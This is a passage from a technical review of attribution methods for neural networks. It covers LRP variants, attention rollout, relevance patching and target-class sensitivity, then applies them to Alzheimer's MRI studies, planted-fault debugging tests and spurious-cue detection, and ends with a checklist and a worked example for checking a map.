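
| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD |
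|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, ε rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP, γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

Rollout did worse than random scores on both LLaMa tasks, which fits its bias towards early tokens. In the image model, most of AttnLRP's advantage came from the γ rule, which alone raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP's special treatment of attention added only 0.13. The same conflict appeared in convolutional networks, where rules that suppress negative contributions gave cleaner and more faithful maps but moved closer to the rule that loses rank.

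None of these columns measures sensitivity to the target. The faithfulness tests evaluate explanations only of the network's actual output. On SQuAD, a method would score just as well if it always highlighted the answer in the passage, regardless of which token it was supposed to explain.

Conservation is also less settled for transformers than the rules suggest. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position, and so lose the relevance that belongs to it.

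### What a converged attention product leaves free

Even if the attention matrices multiply to rank 1, a signed rule can keep the target. Consider a transformer with one head per layer and no skip connections, feed-forward layers or normalisation, and treat the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. The logit of target $k$ is then

$$f_k = \sum_t p_t \, (g_k^\top x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input vector of token $t$ and $p_t$ is its weight in the product of the attention matrices. The vector $g_k$ collects all the value and output weights on the way to logit $k$. The relevance of token $t$ is $p_t\,(g_k^\top x_t)$.

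Loss of rank makes $p$ the same for every position where the map could be read. It does not affect $g_k$, which comes from matrices with both positive and negative entries. Suppose $p = (4/7, 3/7)$, the tokens "cat" and "dog" have the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the targets have $g_{\text{cat}} = (2,-1)$ and $g_{\text{dog}} = (-1,2)$. The two targets then have different maps, $(1.14, -0.43)$ for "cat" and $(-0.57, 0.86)$ for "dog".

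In a generative model, however, $p$ could concentrate on the first token. Every map would then put almost all its relevance there, and the target could change only the amount. Achtibat and colleagues show a case that somewhat resembles this. For a question about an expedition to Mount Everest, CP-LRP concentrated on the start-of-text marker, while AttnLRP scored the correct token in the passage highest. A single example cannot establish the cause. A real transformer also adds up many paths through different heads and skip connections, so $p$ and $g_k$ do not separate this neatly.

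### Relevance patching and the target token

Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models look for circuits, small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. Activation patching tests a component directly by replacing its activation on one prompt with its value from a second prompt and recording how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's difference in activation by the gradient.

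Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. For a component $n$, relevance patching estimates the effect as

$$\hat c(n) = \big( n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}}) \big)^\top \rho_n ,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the relevance per unit of activation on the original prompt. They used the basic LRP rule for linear layers, which keeps both signs, and no special rule for attention.

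Their test prompts mention two people and end just before the name of the one who receives something, as in "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to". The second prompt swaps the roles. The measured output is the difference between the logits of the two names. Over 100 pairs of prompts, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed how well each estimate correlated with the true effects from activation patching. In each cell, the first number is for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching:

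| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The residual stream is the running sum that the skip connections carry from block to block. Relevance patching was better in every comparison except one, but its estimates were much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, though small by current standards.

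These results bear on target sensitivity because the backward pass starts with +1 on one name and −1 on the other. If the layers below had lost the distinction between the names, the two signals would nearly cancel and leave a fixed pattern unrelated to the choice. The correlation of 0.96 with real interventions on the feed-forward outputs makes that unlikely for GPT-2 Large. Some of the agreement comes from the other factor in the formula, the difference in activation between the two prompts, which gives unchanged components a score of zero. But attribution patching uses the same factor and reached a correlation of only 0.01, so the LRP coefficients must contribute substantially.

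Starting from a difference between logits also avoids an ambiguity that Gairola and colleagues found in maps of single logits. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes those maps but not the probabilities.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used the method to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, attributing outputs such as the probability of "likes" minus that of "like". They worked with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into more interpretable parts. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. The circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps where this method needed one backward pass.

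A direct test of the target token's effect would keep the prompt fixed and compare the map for "likes" with the map for "like" or for an unrelated word. Neither Achtibat and colleagues nor Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report this comparison. Chefer and colleagues applied their method to film reviews with BERT, but varied the target class only in their image tests.

The evidence from random weights is similarly indirect. Biccari and colleagues found that rollout spread attribution almost evenly over the inputs in untrained networks and less evenly in trained ones. Rollout's output therefore changes with training, although it cannot change with the class. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT's weights, but they were testing integrated gradients. The AttnLRP and RelP evaluations compare methods on trained models only.

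Sixt and colleagues measured CSC on convolutional networks, but none of the studies by Chefer, Achtibat or Rezaei Jafari and their colleagues reports it for a transformer. Measuring it there would take little computation, and the result would be easier to interpret than at the pixels of a convolutional network. In LLaMa 2-7b every token has 4,096 channels, and the cosine between two unrelated vectors with that many dimensions rarely exceeds 0.05, so alignment would stand out even at the input.

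## What the maps can be used for in practice

A map that stays the same for every target class can still be useful, because different uses need different kinds of task sensitivity:

| Use | What the map has to depend on |
|---|---|
| Finding where the evidence for any class lies | The image and the lower layers |
| Explaining one class against another | The target class |
| Debugging the upper layers | The upper layers' weights |
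| Detecting reliance on a spurious cue | Whether the trained network uses the cue |

The z-plus rule and guided backpropagation are candidates for the first use, but not for the second or third. Whether they suit the fourth depends on where in the network the reliance arises. If training has made the lower layers respond strongly to a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, a z-plus map can highlight the tag. But if only the last layer determines whether the network relies on the tag, a map that has lost rank cannot show whether it does.

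### Alzheimer's disease in brain scans

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) applied the z-plus rule to a network that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. They had 969 MRI scans of 344 people, and the network classified 87.96% of the test scans correctly. The hippocampus shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and among correctly classified patients, smaller hippocampi tended to receive more relevance, with a correlation of −0.560 between size and relevance. For guided backpropagation the correlation was 0.096, not significantly different from zero.

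The LRP maps also contained much more relevance for patients than for healthy people, while guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both groups. Böhle and colleagues take this as a sign that LRP shows evidence for the disease. But every map explained the "Alzheimer's" output, and under LRP's conservation rule the total relevance equals that output's score. If a patient scores 0.9 and a healthy person 0.1, two maps with exactly the same pattern differ ninefold in every brain region. The overall contrast between the groups therefore reflects the difference in their scores. The correlation with hippocampal volume could partly have the same cause, since a patient with a higher score gets more relevance everywhere. Dividing the hippocampal relevance by the total would show how much of the correlation remains.

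The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* describes these LRP maps as more class-discriminative than those from guided backpropagation. The LRP maps do distinguish better between the two groups of people, but the study did not compare maps for two target classes.

Sixt and colleagues cite this study as a case where insensitivity to the later layers may not be too problematic. They reason that local low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and that the scans contain no conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain.

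The second half of this reason is doubtful. According to Böhle and colleagues, the network has to balance evidence for and against the disease, and a region that looks healthy can lower the "Alzheimer's" score. They add that the disease can be highly localised, especially in its early stages. Most of the relevance was in the temporal lobe in one of their patients and in frontal areas in another. If the maps for "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" look alike, a doctor can't tell from a bright hippocampus whether the network detected it as shrunken or intact.

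### Lesions in a known place

An experiment with artificial lesions tests the reason more directly, because it meets both conditions by design. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) generated two classes of images, one without lesions and one with two round lesions, each 10 pixels across. The background was either a smooth random texture or a slice from a real brain scan. They trained a network on 42,000 images for each background, and average accuracy was 98.27% on the texture and 94.21% on the brain slices. They then compared eight attribution methods on 200 images with lesions, measuring how well each map matched the true lesion locations.

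The gradient did relatively well on both backgrounds. LRP-z did well on the brain slices but less well on the texture, and PatternNet did better on the texture. The maps from guided backpropagation, Deconvnet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background, which also strongly influenced the maps from Deep Taylor Decomposition.

So an insensitive method is safe only if the lesion is a local, low-level feature without conflicting evidence and also stands out from everything else that activates the lower layers. However, the gradient, LRP-z and PatternAttribution, which keep information about the class, marked lesions in images that had none, mostly on the brain slices.

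### Outlines left by preprocessing

Low-level features can also predict the label for the wrong reason. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, computed z-plus maps for Alzheimer's classifiers and found relevance outside the brain tissue. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards relevance inside the brain. With scans aligned to a standard template, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients and controls) rose from 74.27% to 86.19%. Removing the skull from the images beforehand gave 79.45%, and a simple regression on three brain volumes gave 82.00%. The study had no separate test set, so these figures may be too high. Still, the gain in accuracy is better evidence of improvement than the new maps, because the training itself pushed relevance into the brain.

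Skull-stripping, the usual software step that removes everything around the brain, leaves an artificial edge. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues suspected in advance that networks use this edge. They trained the same architecture on eight versions of 1,980 scans, with or without the skull, and with the grey levels either intact or reduced to black and white at one of three thresholds. Accuracy was 81.63% on skull-stripped scans with intact grey levels, 81.56% on their black-and-white versions at the highest threshold, and 71.12% on scans with the skull and intact grey levels.

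The network therefore hardly needs the texture of the brain tissue. The z-plus maps for the skull-stripped versions also resembled each other, but that is weaker evidence, because this rule tends to produce similar maps for images with the same outline anyway. The accuracies don't prove that the network relies on an artefact, however. Tinauer and colleagues chose thresholds that preserve patterns of atrophy, so the outline may also carry real signs of the disease.

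### Planted faults

Experimenters who plant a fault know what a good map should show. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to test 15 attribution methods.

For the first fault, the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal. The maps matched a mask of the background with an SSIM between 0.78 and 0.98. These scores overstate the agreement, because the researchers had weighted the mask by the method's own map of the empty background. A method that redraws any background would also score well. Against an unweighted mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

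For the second fault, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared an image's map from a network trained on its correct label with its map from a network trained on the wrong label. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would hardly help anyone find labelling errors.

The third fault was an accidental reset of weights in VGG-16, which amounts to the cascading randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, Deconvnet, Deep Taylor Decomposition and PatternAttribution failed it again, as did PatternNet and a preset mixture of LRP rules. These methods are therefore unsuitable for debugging the upper layers. A developer would notice a complete reset from the accuracy alone, but a subtler error in the last layers would not show up in their maps.

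Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions and maps, and asked them to rate whether it was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. In that order, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. People rejected a network trained on mislabelled data more firmly (1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they saw its wrong predictions.

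### Known and unknown cues

In practice, a user often doesn't know which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this case with three planted cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as reliant if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into the cue's class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The table gives the SSIM for the tag in hand X-rays, where the networks estimated a child's bone-age group:

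| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, reliant network: map and true tag location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network: map and true tag location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: maps from the reliant and the normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation scores highest in the first row, which represents a user who already suspects the tag. It also scores highest in the second row, where the network ignores the tag and the map shouldn't highlight it. Its score rises by 0.20 when the network learns to rely on the tag, about as much as for integrated gradients, so the map does reflect the fault. But someone with only one network and one map can't see that rise. For dog breeds, the gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better when the network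 ignored it (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71).

The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. The two networks' guided maps look very similar. The other methods' maps differ more, but noise alone would lower their SSIM, and a difference on untagged images doesn't reveal the tag. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a user who suspected it.

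In a second study, 200 people rated networks on the same five-point scale, and the researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a network that relied on such a cue was 3 whether or not participants had been told about the cues, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. Participants clearly rejected the reliant network only when they knew about the cues and used TCAV, which tests a network's dependence on concepts the user names. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class the cue favours. The study did not include LRP.

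LRP's best-known success was revealing that a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Nobody had planted the tag, but this doesn't contradict the results for unknown cues, because people could see it in the horse pictures they inspected. The discovery also relied on more than one map. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the LRP maps of many images into clusters, so a person can review a few typical strategies instead of thousands of maps. The person still has to recognise that a cluster reflects a shortcut.

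Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works when data are scarce and the cue almost always accompanies the label. They built the biased datasets themselves, so they knew the cues, and they compared five ways to correct a network. Four of these require information about which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender ran each of the four twice, once with the true information and once with groups derived from SpRAy.

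SpRAy struggled with complex features and with very small groups of exceptions, such as horses without a tag. These exceptions are the images a developer most needs to correct the network. Methods that use explanations generally did better than the others, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It needs no group information. It works by adding images altered just enough to change the prediction, so its success is not evidence that LRP maps are useful. Delzer and Bender also found that choosing between corrected networks was unreliable because the validation data contained too few exceptions.

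### What a study should report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Several items bear on modified propagation rules:

- The exact output explained, such as a logit or a probability.
- Whether the displayed scores are signed, absolute, rescaled or clipped.
- Which mathematical guarantees hold. For LRP, this depends on the rule.
- The result of at least one randomisation test, on weights or on labels.
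- At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
- The known failures that may apply. The survey links modified backpropagation to failed randomisation tests and gives guided backpropagation as the example.

It adds that a method largely insensitive to the network's weights cannot by itself support strong claims about that network's reasoning.

However, the checklist doesn't require authors to state the conservation rule, even though it is one of the five mathematical choices the survey uses to describe attribution methods. "We used LRP" could then mean LRP-z or the z-plus rule, which behave in opposite ways when the target class changes. A study should name the rule for every layer, with its constants, and state how it treats biases and normalisation layers. The checklist also doesn't require a second target class, and it accepts a label test in place of a weight test, though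 a map can pass a label test without depending on the upper layers.

### Checking one map

Suppose a network is given an image of a cat and a dog, and its logits are 8 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". A z-plus map for "cat" puts 40% of the relevance on the cat's face, 30% on the dog's face, 25% on the cat's body and 5% on the background. The numbers are invented, but the steps apply to any map.

1. Compute the map for "dog". Here the shares are 40%, 31%, 24% and 5%, so the order of the regions is the same.
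2. Replace the last layer's weights with random ones, confirm that the logits have changed, and compute the "cat" map again. Repeat this with several random draws. In one draw the logit falls to −0.5, and all scores become negative in the original proportions.
3. Compare the maps with and without their signs. In this draw the signed rank correlation is −1 and the unsigned one is 1, a complete reversal, which counts as no change. If the signed correlation were near 0 and the unsigned one high, the user should display the signs.
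4. Blur each region in turn and record both logits, with a background patch of the same size as a control.

| Blurred region | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Lead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Cat's face | 5 | 7.2 | −2.2 |
| Dog's face | 8.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Background patch | 7.9 | 6.9 | 1 |

The conclusions depend on the combination of results:

| New target | Random last layer | Blurring the top region lowers the target's logit | Blurring it does no more than the control |
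|---|---|---|---|
| Same map | Same map, or a complete reversal | The region matters to the logit. The map gives no reason for this class over another. | No claim about the prediction. |
| Same map | Different map | The region matters. The classes may share evidence, in which case blurring should lower both logits. | The map depends on the last layer, but there is no evidence that it shows what matters. |
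| Different map | Same map | Look for an error in the test. | Look for an error in the test. |
| Different map | Different map | The region supports the target. If the other logit falls less, it also favours the target over that class. | The differences may be noise. No claim about the region. |

The third row points to an error because, in an ordinary backward pass, both changes affect only the vector that enters the layers below. If one changes the map, the other should too.

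The example belongs in the first row, on the left. The map supports the claim that both faces strongly activate the network, but not that the dog's face is evidence for "cat", since blurring that face raised the "cat" logit from 8 to 8.5. To explain why the network preferred "cat", the user has to rely on the blurring results, which could have been obtained without the map.
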